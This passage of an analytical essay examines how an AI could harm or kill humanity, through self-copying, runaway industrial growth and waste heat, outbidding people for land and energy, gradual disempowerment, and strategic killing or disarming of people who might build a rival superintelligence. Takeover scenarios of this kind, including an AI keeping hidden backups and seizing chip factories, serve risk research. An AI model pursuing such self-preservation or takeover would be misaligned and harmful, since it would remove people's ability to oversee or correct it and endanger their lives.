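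Grey goo combines all three in one object, but that object is probably too small to hold a copy of an AI. The language model Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, or about 430 billion bits. Even if one atom could store each bit, the model would need about 6,000 times as many atoms as Freitas's smallest replicator contains. Many replicators could share the storage, or the AI could build bigger ones. But an AI that released grey goo would more likely be using simple machines as equipment, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

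An AI also has reasons not to copy its own mind too freely. A copy would be a good ally if both wanted the same outcome in the world, such as more paperclips, but a rival with the same abilities if each wanted a high score for itself. Copies might also develop different goals if they worked apart for a long time. For most jobs, an AI could use simpler machines that had no goals of their own and posed less of a threat to it.

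An AI that wanted to survive wouldn't need many copies of itself either. A dozen backups in different countries would protect it against most accidents, and a thirteenth would add very little. Self-preservation could explain why an AI spread to other computers, but not why it would cover the planet with copies, unless it expected people to hunt them down.

### Copying as a stage

An AI with no interest in copies for their own sake might still spend most of its time making them. Suppose an AI has one factory and ten years to make paperclips. Each year, every factory can either build another factory or make one batch of clips. If the AI makes clips from the start, it ends up with ten batches. If it builds factories for the first five years, it has 32 of them and makes 160 batches. If it builds factories for the first eight years, it has 256 and makes 512 batches.

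For eight of the ten years, someone watching this AI would see only factories making factories, and might conclude that copying was its goal. The AI would switch to clips only when a new factory no longer had time to make more clips than the resources needed to build it could produce directly, or when it ran short of materials. It might then melt down the factories for the metal. Freitas's "Build/Destroy" attack also begins with a copying stage, but its second stage is an attack instead of production.

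The copying claim adds most to the argument about resources at this stage of growth. Two factories need little land, but after 20 more doublings there would be about two million of them. An AI that began in an empty desert could therefore seem to leave people alone for many doublings and then come into conflict with them fairly suddenly. The timing would depend on how long each doubling took.

Copying could also be an end in itself, as it is for grey goo. A developer could, by design or by mistake, train an AI to value having more copies of itself. Or, if nobody corrected the small differences between copies, copying might gradually become the goal, as in the 2010 paper's description of AIs that evolve under competition.

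An AI that cared about paperclips would have a strong reason to prevent its descendants from caring only about reproducing, because they would use up its wire. It could check each copy against the original and destroy any that differed, which is far easier with digital files than with DNA. Copying is therefore most likely to become a goal in itself where no single AI is in control.

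## Industrial growth and waste heat

An AI could expand industry without molecular assemblers by using ordinary robots to mine ore, make steel and build factories that make more robots. This industry would double far more slowly than grey goo, but it would require only an AI good enough to run it without people, and no new physics or chemistry. The first harm would probably be the loss of farmland to machines and solar panels. If growth went on long enough, the heat from the machinery could kill people too.

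### How fast factories could build factories

The most detailed recent estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, but assumes no other new technology. Such an AI could also operate robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

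Extra factories are of little use today without extra workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the workers, nearly everything they produced could go into growth.

Binder works out how fast that growth would be from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

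In the simplest case, suppose a factory costs 100 units of goods and makes 79 units a year after repairs and running costs. If the owner reinvests continuously, the growth rate is 0.79 a year, and

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate = 0.69 / 0.79 = 0.88 years

or between ten and eleven months. That is also Binder's main result for the whole US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, with factories running almost non-stop. The table shows how the doubling time changes with his assumptions.

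| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run almost non-stop and all output goes into growth | 10 to 11 months |
| The same, but metal ores get harder to mine | about 11 months |
| Half of all output goes to people | about 20 months |
| The economy stops using fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run at today's hours | just over 2 years |

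These rates apply only once the economy has reorganized around growth. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Part 1 describes its result as in line with several earlier estimates that assume full automation, including the one in Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought.

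### Doubts about the growth rates

Robot production is growing much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time at about three years. Output can't rise much faster until companies build new factories, and a shortage of high-precision reducers (the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move accurately) limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. But that limit is 30 times current production, and Epoch AI expects it to rise.

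Computer chips may be a worse problem. One reader of Part 1 argued that chipmaking is so complex, and takes so long to expand, that even huge spending might not double production every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could afford to build extra capacity early. This is a good answer if the difficulty is cost, but it is less convincing for the most advanced chips, which depend on machines that only one company makes.

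The economists Jones and Tonetti emphasise "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do and that hold back everything else. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving, about 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This seems right, and such growth would transform the economy, but it amounts to only a little over four doublings. Overheating the planet would take nine or ten doublings of today's energy use, so the waste-heat scenario requires an AI that can automate practically everything in industry.

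The Foundation for American Innovation's paper *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts based on models in which output rises in proportion to the stock of machines. Its author expects AI to speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than the forecasters expect. Binder's calculation has the same feature, since it assumes that the thousandth factory will be about as productive as the first. He corrects for poorer ores and construction delays, but he can't correct for bottlenecks that have never appeared in an economy growing by 2 or 3% a year.

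Another reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Someone replied with a story about people who land on an alien planet and build automated factories among unimportant "native critters". The factories can keep doubling whether or not the critters want anything they make. If the critters have something useful, the builders can buy it, trick them out of it, push them aside or kill them.

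The first reader was asking about an economy that people still controlled, and the objection is a good one in that case. People might stop after a few doublings because they were content, though an arms race could keep them going for longer. An AI that had taken over would not have that reason to stop.

None of this makes rapid growth likely. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, because Binder assumes an AI that can do everyone's job cheaply, and most of the uncertainty is in that assumption.

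### Land, air and water

The fastest-growing power supply that Binder describes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* would also use a great deal of land. Robots would unroll solar panels made of plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick on the ground and replace them after a year. The panels are designed to be quick to reproduce rather than durable. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Allowing for the factories that make the parts and for transport delays, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

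Nobody has built such a system, and some of the materials have not proved durable enough. Binder also thinks robots and chips could be harder to multiply than panels. But the design shows that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year.

Covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times what human technology uses today. That is about 40 watts per square metre, a hundred times the roughly 0.4 watts per square metre that a good wheat field produces in food energy. An AI with no interest in wheat would therefore have a clear reason to replace the crop with panels.

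Most of the conflict over land would come in the last few doublings. The world's data centres drew about 55 GW on average in 2025. Panels of this kind could have supplied that from about 1,400 square kilometres, less than the area of Greater London. But once panels covered 1% of the land, fewer than seven more doublings would cover all of it.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose their farmland without anyone setting out to kill them. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend them, and many come to believe robots deserve moral rights. Some countries grant those rights and eventually let AI systems stand for office.

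In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon outdo people at almost every job. They become the main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of voters. In more and more places, farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse. Some people revolt, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years of the world giving up on agriculture.

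Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid and don't estimate its probability. It illustrates the habitat claim well because it involves no sudden takeover and no AI that hates people. The killing of the rebels is deliberate, but it can still come from indifference, as when the family poisons the ants in their kitchen.

People could survive on a fraction of today's farmland, so the story's weak point is that everyone starves only if farming ends in practically every country, including those where people still hold power. That is easier in the story because robots can vote, but many governments would surely refuse to allow this.

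Mining and manufacturing on this scale would also damage air and water. According to Part 4, producing a tonne of copper means processing about 200 tonnes of rock. A solar power system of 10¹⁵ watts, a sixth of the maximum, would need 884 million tonnes of copper. Producing that much would mean processing about 180 billion tonnes of rock, six times the weight of everything people now build in a year. Crushed rock from copper mines can leak acid and toxic metals into rivers.

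If the one-year panels covered all the land, robots would have to dispose of about 15 billion tonnes of used film a year, most of it plastic. That is roughly 30 times the plastic people make now. An AI with no room left to expand would probably switch to longer-lasting panels, but it would have little reason to clean up the old ones. Governments restrict pollution today mainly because people complain that it poisons them.

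### How people would be cooked

Yudkowsky has also described how waste heat from industry could kill people. According to *Forget woke chatbots*, he said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that if fusion plants and computing centres run by AI expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

Nearly all the energy that machines use, including the electricity that runs a computer, ends up as waste heat. The Earth can shed this heat, like the heat from Freitas's replicators, only by radiating it to space. A warmer surface radiates more, so if machines add heat, the planet warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it.

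According to the physics blog Do the Math, energy use growing steadily at 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years. The Earth is much smaller than the Sun, so its surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate that much power.

Energy sources differ in how much heat they add to the Earth. Fusion, fission and coal release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is extra heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would have reflected, which is about 30% of incoming sunlight. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel would therefore add heat equal to only 30% of the energy it collected.

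Real panels have less of an advantage because they turn only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. To supply one watt, a black panel must absorb five, of which 1.5 would otherwise have gone back to space. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity releases three watts for each watt it supplies, so by this estimate solar power adds half as much heat. In practice, panels would add even less, at least outside bright deserts, because clouds reflect much of the 30% before it reaches the ground.

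Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat the Earth receives against the heat it radiates. With their figures for the Earth, the formula becomes

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the extra heat in watts per square metre, 288 K (15°C) is the Earth's average surface temperature, and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs in watts per square metre. At present Q is about 0.04. Greenhouse gases from human activity have a much larger effect, of about 2.7 watts per square metre.

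If the 55 GW that data centres drew in 2025 kept doubling, along with the industry that supplied them, and fusion provided all the new power, the machines would use 2 × 10¹⁶ watts after about 18.5 doublings. This leaves out the heat that the fusion plants themselves would waste. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the machines' power is about 39 watts per square metre, ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air (about 4 watts per square metre). The formula gives a warming of 11°C.

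The next table gives the year the machines would reach various levels, counting from mid-2025. The first row matches the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

| Extra heat (W/m²) | Warming | Doublings | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2°C | 15.2 | 2041 | 2056 | 2101 |
| 20 | 6°C | 17.5 | 2043 | 2061 | 2113 |
| 39 | 11°C | 18.5 | 2044 | 2062 | 2118 |
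| 172 | 42°C | 20.6 | 2046 | 2067 | 2129 |

The table shows how little time would separate a mild problem from a fatal one. If the machines' heat output doubled every year, it would go from matching the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide to causing 11°C of warming in just over three years. The dates in the table aren't forecasts, since nobody has a working fusion power station or an AI that can build one every few minutes.

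Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds, 6°C and 42°C. Simulations by other researchers suggest that a rapid rise of 6°C could set off a worldwide collapse of ecosystems. Balbi and Lingam also cite work suggesting that about 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. In air that is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating and the body can't get rid of its own heat, so Yudkowsky's "cooked" is not much of an exaggeration. At roughly 42°C of warming, a planet starts to lose its oceans.

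The formula probably underestimates the warming. It gives only 1.2°C for doubled carbon dioxide, whereas climate scientists expect about 3°C, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If warming from waste heat were amplified similarly, each level of warming would arrive at least one doubling earlier. The ocean would delay the warming a little. At 39 watts per square metre, its top 70 metres would take about three months to warm by the first degree.

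Human energy use is about 20 trillion watts, so reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ watts would take about ten doublings. If total energy use followed Binder's schedule for electricity, in which the first doubling takes four years, the second two years, and the rest one or two years each, this would take 14 to 22 years. At 2% growth a year, roughly the average since 1800, it would take about 350 years. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within a thousand years. Continued growth in energy use would therefore cause a waste-heat problem even without AI, but AI could bring it forward by centuries.

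Greater efficiency would not postpone the limit set by waste heat for long. If machines did the same work with a tenth of the energy, industrial output could double only about 3.3 more times before producing the same amount of heat.

Fuel is a more serious obstacle, which is why the scenario needs fusion. At 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, even reactors that used every atom of uranium would burn about 8 million tonnes a year, roughly all the uranium geologists have identified on land. The sea contains hundreds of times as much, but at very low concentrations. Fusion fuel is far more plentiful, though Binder expects fusion plants to be large and slow to build, so it would be hard to multiply them.

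Solar panels on the ground couldn't supply this much power, because they would run out of land at 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. They might still add as much as 30 watts of heat per square metre by darkening the land, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. But the panels would have covered people's fields by then, so people would be more likely to starve than to overheat.

### Would the oceans boil?

Some people go further than Yudkowsky's remark and say that AI would boil the oceans. Heating all the seawater on Earth to 100°C and turning it into steam would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines using 2 × 10¹⁶ watts would need about 5,700 years to supply that, even if no heat escaped. Nearly all of it would escape, because once the planet was about 11°C warmer than it is now, it would radiate the added heat into space as fast as the machines produced it.

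By the same formula, machines would have to give off about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts to keep the Earth's surface at 100°C, which is more than all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. Their heat output would reach that level after only three and a half more doublings, so an industry that never stopped growing could boil the oceans. Turning all that water into steam would still take over a century if machines put another 10¹⁸ watts into the sea and all of that heat stayed there.

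The oceans could also disappear without boiling. At an average surface temperature of around 57°C, water vapour would rise high enough for sunlight to break it up, and the hydrogen would slowly escape into space. But people would die long before either happened, so killing them would take far less heat than the phrase suggests.

### What might prevent it

The waste-heat limit applies to a single planet, so an AI that wanted to keep growing would have a good reason to build elsewhere. Balbi and Lingam describe this as a way for a civilisation to keep increasing its energy use without ruining its home planet, by releasing the heat in open space or on lifeless worlds. If an AI did this early, the Earth might warm very little.

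Timing therefore matters. Being able to build elsewhere doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to shut down its factories on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the same point about resources in general. The AI might put new factories in space only once Earth had become a worse place for them than space, and by then people might already have been harmed.

The AI could also shade the planet. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space. Offsetting 39 watts per square metre would require blocking about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. Crops would grow less well, but this would harm people much less than 11°C of warming.

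Heat impairs machines too, so even an AI that didn't care about people would want to limit it. But machines tolerate much more heat than people do. Computer chips often run at over 60°C. The maximum efficiency of a power station is 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc is the temperature of its surroundings and Th that of its heat source, both in kelvin. With a heat source at 600 K, warming the surroundings from 288 K to 299 K lowers the maximum from 52% to 50%. An AI might well accept a small loss of efficiency in return for many times more power, and it could keep growing until temperatures were far above the level that kills people.

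A shortage of materials might stall growth first. Binder's own figures suggest that his solar power system would run short of caesium and iodine at around 10¹⁴ watts, though he thinks other designs could do without caesium and that the sea could supply iodine. Covering all the land with panels would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, and he lists known resources of only 1,500 million. That is enough for a little over a quarter of the land, although he says copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of it. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses, so a copper shortage would probably slow growth without ending it.

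People might also agree to stop. Binder doubts it, because any country that allowed the robots would quickly become far richer than its neighbours, so "Someone would say yes". This argument is strong for the first few doublings, which would make countries rich and do limited harm, but weaker later on, when each new power station would visibly be warming everyone. Governments that still controlled their industries would then have a strong shared interest in stopping. But at one doubling a year they might have only about three years to agree, and governments have spent more than 30 years negotiating about carbon dioxide.

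A single AI in control of everything wouldn't need an agreement, and would stop adding power stations once the harm to it from more heat outweighed the benefit of the extra power. Several competing AIs could find it harder to stop, because each would get the whole benefit of its own next power station but bear only a share of the extra heat. Together they might make the planet hotter than any of them wanted.

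## Competition for energy, land and chips through markets

If an AI, or the company running it, could pay more for land and electricity than other buyers, people could lose the resources they live on through a long series of legal sales, without the AI seizing anything. This is partly what happens in Critch and Tsimerman's story, where farmers give up their crops because solar panels pay better.

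### What data centres do to electricity prices

Data centres already compete with other users for electricity. The buyers are companies that expect customers to pay for the computing, not AIs with aims of their own. This competition is therefore evidence of how markets respond to a rich new buyer, but not of what an AI would want.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Their electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3%, the International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency puts their 2025 use at 485 terawatt-hours and expects about 950 in 2030, or 3% of world electricity demand.

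The share is much larger in some places. A Harvard-led study described in Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* found that very large data centres alone used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in Virginia and 18.6% in Oregon.

A big new customer can raise electricity prices for everyone because grid operators run the cheapest power stations first and turn to more expensive ones as demand grows. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled which American power stations would have run each hour with and without data centres. They found that existing data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average. By 2028 the increase could reach 20% with moderate construction, or 50% if companies build the data centres they have proposed and use them heavily.

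Households also pay for the grid, and researchers disagree about how much data centres have added to their bills. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports a Cornell University study of four American power grids. In 2025, data centres accounted for $8.25 billion of infrastructure spending on those grids but paid about $3 billion of it. The formulas for sharing such costs are often based on past consumption, and planned data centres have none. Poorer and rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

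Other estimates are lower. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* describes a working paper in which researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that new data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4% of the total rise. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month. EPRI (2026), a research institute that works closely with the electricity industry, found no evidence that costs had shifted onto households and found that the cost per unit of electricity falls as demand grows.

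These results conflict less than they appear to. Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* reports that consultants at the Brattle Group modelled one very large new customer joining the grid under dozens of scenarios. Other customers' rates fell by about 6% in some scenarios and rose by about 9% in others, depending mostly on how much spare capacity the grid had, whether the new customer used as much power as promised, and who had to pay for upgrades.

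Some factories are more exposed to high electricity prices than households are. A blog post, *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, argues that aluminium smelters shut down when electricity reaches $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour, while AI data centres keep buying because computing earns far more than the power costs. If so, a lasting electricity shortage would close smelters before it slowed AI. Something similar has happened with memory chips. In December 2025, as AI companies bought more of them, the manufacturer Micron announced it would end its consumer brand, Crucial, and concentrate on larger customers.

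### Bidding for a wheat field

Higher prices for electricity and laptops are much less serious than starvation. A rough calculation shows how much prices would have to rise before this kind of competition threatened people's food.

A hectare of good farmland yields about 8 tonnes of wheat a year, worth $1,600 at $200 a tonne. A solar farm on the same hectare might generate 700 megawatt-hours a year, worth $28,000 at $40 each. If the equipment costs $14,000 a year, the solar company could pay up to $14,000 a year for the land. Even with no growing costs, a farmer could match that only if wheat sold for $1,750 a tonne.

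About 220 kg of wheat, which costs $44 today, would supply one person's calories for a year. The table shows what that wheat would cost if it had to compete with solar panels for land.

| Electricity price per MWh | Most the solar company could pay per hectare | Matching wheat price per tonne | One person's wheat for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $14,000 | $1,750 | $390 |
| $100 | $56,000 | $7,000 | $1,500 |
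| $400 | $266,000 | $33,250 | $7,300 |

On these figures, solar companies can already outbid wheat farmers. Farming survives because a small part of the land can meet the demand for electricity, and because more panels would lower the price of power while less wheat would raise the price of food. To reach the last row, demand for electricity would have to be so high that buyers still paid $400 after panels had covered the deserts and all other land not used to grow food.

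Companies that sell AI to people probably couldn't keep paying energy and land prices high enough to make food unaffordable, because their customers would have little left to spend on AI. An economy in which AIs mostly worked for other AIs might be able to keep paying those prices.

The poor would go hungry first. If wheat cost each person $390 a year, most people in rich countries would pay reluctantly, but hundreds of millions of people live on less than $3 a day. At $7,300 a year, wheat alone would cost more than most people on Earth earn. People who owned farms could still eat what they grew.

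### Comparative advantage

People who expect humans and AIs to get along through trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky thinks this appeal is a mistake, but he illustrates the result in a 2024 thread, republished by MIRI, with an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

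| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns, which takes 8 hours, and swaps them for 15 hot dogs that would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent on the buns.

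Trade would still help both countries if Freedonia were a thousand times faster at everything. Freedonia would still give up 2.25 buns to make each hot dog, and Sylvania would give up 1.5, so both would gain by trading a hot dog for any number of buns in between. This is why economists aren't persuaded by the reply that AI will be much better than people at every job.

But labour is the only scarce thing in this example. Sylvania's workers continue to exist whatever happens, and nobody else has a use for the land they stand on. Yudkowsky objects that real workers take up land and energy, which a more productive party might put to better use.

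*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of trade measured in energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy they would have used to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

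The AI has gained 10 joules. With the 10,000 joules the person used, it could have made 500 videos.

If the person owns that energy, they can gain a lot by selling it to the AI. The AI could pay them 1,000 hamburgers, using 5,000 joules to make them, and still gain far more energy than it used. If someone else owns the energy, the AI can outbid the person for it, and the person gets no hamburgers. Each party's skills are the same in both cases, so we can't use comparative advantage to predict whether the person eats.

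*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that even if some human work always keeps some value, the theorem of comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. Wages could be above zero but too low to live on.

### What happened to the horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell even though horses could still pull carts and pulling things was still what they did best.

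In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; reposted with clarifications in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith explains why cars replaced horses. Horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and once there were cars, that land and labor could earn more in other uses. Food was a lesser problem because calories were getting cheaper.

The comparison with people fails in some important ways. The owners of horses could shrink the herd by breeding fewer foals, and they benefited from replacing horses with cars. The machines that replaced people at work would, at least at first, belong to people other than the workers they replaced. Unlike horses, people also own houses, land and shares, and can vote for a government that restricts the machines.

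These protections work only if someone enforces them. Yudkowsky's other example is the Native Americans, who could trade with Europeans but lost their land anyway. He points out that their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Europeans took the land mostly by conquest and coercion rather than fair purchase, so the example is better evidence of what happens when property rights fail than of what happens while they hold.

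### Could scarce computing power protect wages?

Smith thinks people could have plentiful, well-paid work even if AI were better at every job. He argues that AI needs computing power, which people don't, and that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave the rest of the work to people.

In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can do an hour of a doctor's work worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. But the same unit could do engineering worth $2,000. Using it as a doctor would waste $1,000, so the human keeps the job. Critics object that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that a richer society will also want more of it, so there will always be a more valuable use for the AI.

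This reply confuses the total value of computing with the price of each unit. Since the 1950s, people have spent more and more on computing while the price of a calculation has fallen to a tiny fraction of what it was. Suppose the unit in Smith's example cost $50. Five hours of the human doctor's work are worth one hour of the AI's, so she could charge at most $10 an hour. If the unit cost 50 cents, she could charge at most 10 cents an hour, which is too little to live on even though she would still have her comparative advantage.

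Smith also argues that computing power is hard to expand because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But newer factories produce much more computing power, which is how computing became cheaper while factories became more expensive. Binder also argued that an automated economy could afford extra factories early on. Smith may well be right for years or decades, but the protection from this bottleneck would end once computing power became easier to expand.

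He concedes that in a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages fall suddenly, though not to nothing, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. He also accepts that scarce computing power wouldn't help people if anyone could get more of it by using more energy, since it might then be profitable to starve people and run more AI. In the 2026 repost he says the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he wants laws to prevent it.

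### Living on property or on the state

People who can't earn a living may still own assets. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and people received only 1% of the income, they would have as much in total as they do now. They could still be comfortable, provided that land and energy didn't become much more expensive than everything else.

However, the poorer half of the world's people own only about 2% of the world's wealth. Most people would therefore need a government to tax the owners of AI and share out the money, or to reserve enough farmland and power for human use. Smith thinks most governments would do something like this. He says societies don't seem to allow a few people to own everything while everyone else dies.

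Smith's own historical example gives some reason for doubt. He mentions that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, because the market directed local resources to richer people far away. Britain ruled India at the time, and the starving couldn't vote the government out. Smith's confidence seems reasonable for a government that depends on its people, but less so for one that doesn't.

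Even people who own land could be forced to sell it. A farmer can refuse every offer from a solar company, but many governments tax land according to its market value. If that value rose a hundredfold, the tax could exceed everything the farm earned, and the farmer would have to sell unless the law made an exception.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could stop depending on their people without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments now serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

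If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, every company and government would have a reason to use it, and those that held back would fall behind. Even if no AI planned or wanted this, wages would shrink, and people would have less power as customers, taxpayers and strikers.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through investments or state payments but lose their influence over what the economy does. In the more extreme one, people struggle to get what they need, including enough food, even as total output grows. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making basic goods unaffordable. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on because AI customers are more profitable. Entertainment, including superb virtual worlds, could still be almost free because it would take little more than cheap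 computing.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to survive. Much of its remedy comes late in the process and consists of making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy has a weakness, because a state that is funded by taxes from AI companies and pays its citizens an income no longer needs those citizens, even though they depend on it for everything. They compare it with states funded by oil revenue, which can often ignore their people. State payments could keep people fed for a long time, but people would have little leverage if the payments stopped.

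Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

Recent American politics gives him some support. Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre built near their home, according to a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026). In July 2026, a House of Representatives committee voted 52–0 to advance a bill that would make state regulators consider ways for data centres to pay their own costs, and the White House expanded a voluntary pledge with the same aim, according to HEC Paris. If the lower estimates are right, this happened while data centres were adding only a dollar or two a month to a typical household's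 electricity bill. A threat to the food supply would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction.

Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but they think AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that automated police and armies would eventually make protest useless. Today's resistance comes from voters whom politicians still need, so it doesn't show what people could achieve after losing that leverage. But people would lose it only after letting the early stages pass, and so far they have objected early and loudly. This doesn't entirely reassure Jedlička, who thinks conflict over AI could itself cause sudden upheavals.

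The step from poverty to extinction is the least developed part of the argument. Markets could deprive billions of people of food if wages collapsed and governments did nothing, but markets alone couldn't take land from farmers who owned it and refused to sell. For everyone to die, governments in nearly every country would have to stop protecting human property or tax it away. Even if an AI were indifferent to people, this would happen only if governments were indifferent too or had lost control.

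## Reasons to kill that are not about resources

People who were losing their farmland to machines would probably fight back. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks it unlikely that industrial growth would kill people while they stood by, because that would require them to lose all their power almost instantly. Once people resist, an AI has another reason to kill them, even if it has no use for their land, because they might stop it.

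Strategic killing means killing people on purpose because their deaths would help the AI win or stay safe. A hostile AI would want people dead even if they were powerless, but a strategic killer would stop wanting them dead once they could no longer interfere. An AI with a mild concern for people could still kill them for strategic reasons, just as governments in the Second World War that placed some value on civilian lives bombed cities because they thought it would help them win.

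### People who might build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a strategic reason for killing people as well as the one about energy. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone could not. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than protecting everything the AI owned against whatever they built next. He also thinks it would be easier than monitoring everyone, because people would keep trying to evade the monitoring.

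A commenter on Soares's post replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If each person's guards used that much, guarding everyone would take about 800 billion watts, which is 4% of what human technology uses today and about 15 times what the world's data centres drew in 2025. An AI that had just escaped its developers couldn't supply that much power, but it could once its industry had doubled a few times.

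The AI could also take away the equipment people would need to build a rival. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, only a few key companies handle each step in making the most advanced chips. Seizing their factories and the largest data centres would be a much smaller job than killing 8 billion people. It might not work for ever, since people could hide chips or manage with fewer. But it suggests that the fear of rivals is a strong reason to disarm people and a weaker reason to kill them. That fear gives the AI hardly any reason to kill everyone, because a few thousand survivors couldn't build a chip factory.

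An AI would have most reason to worry soon after its creation, when another laboratory might be only months behind. The threat would then come from a few thousand researchers and their computers rather than from humanity in general.

### Winning and keeping power

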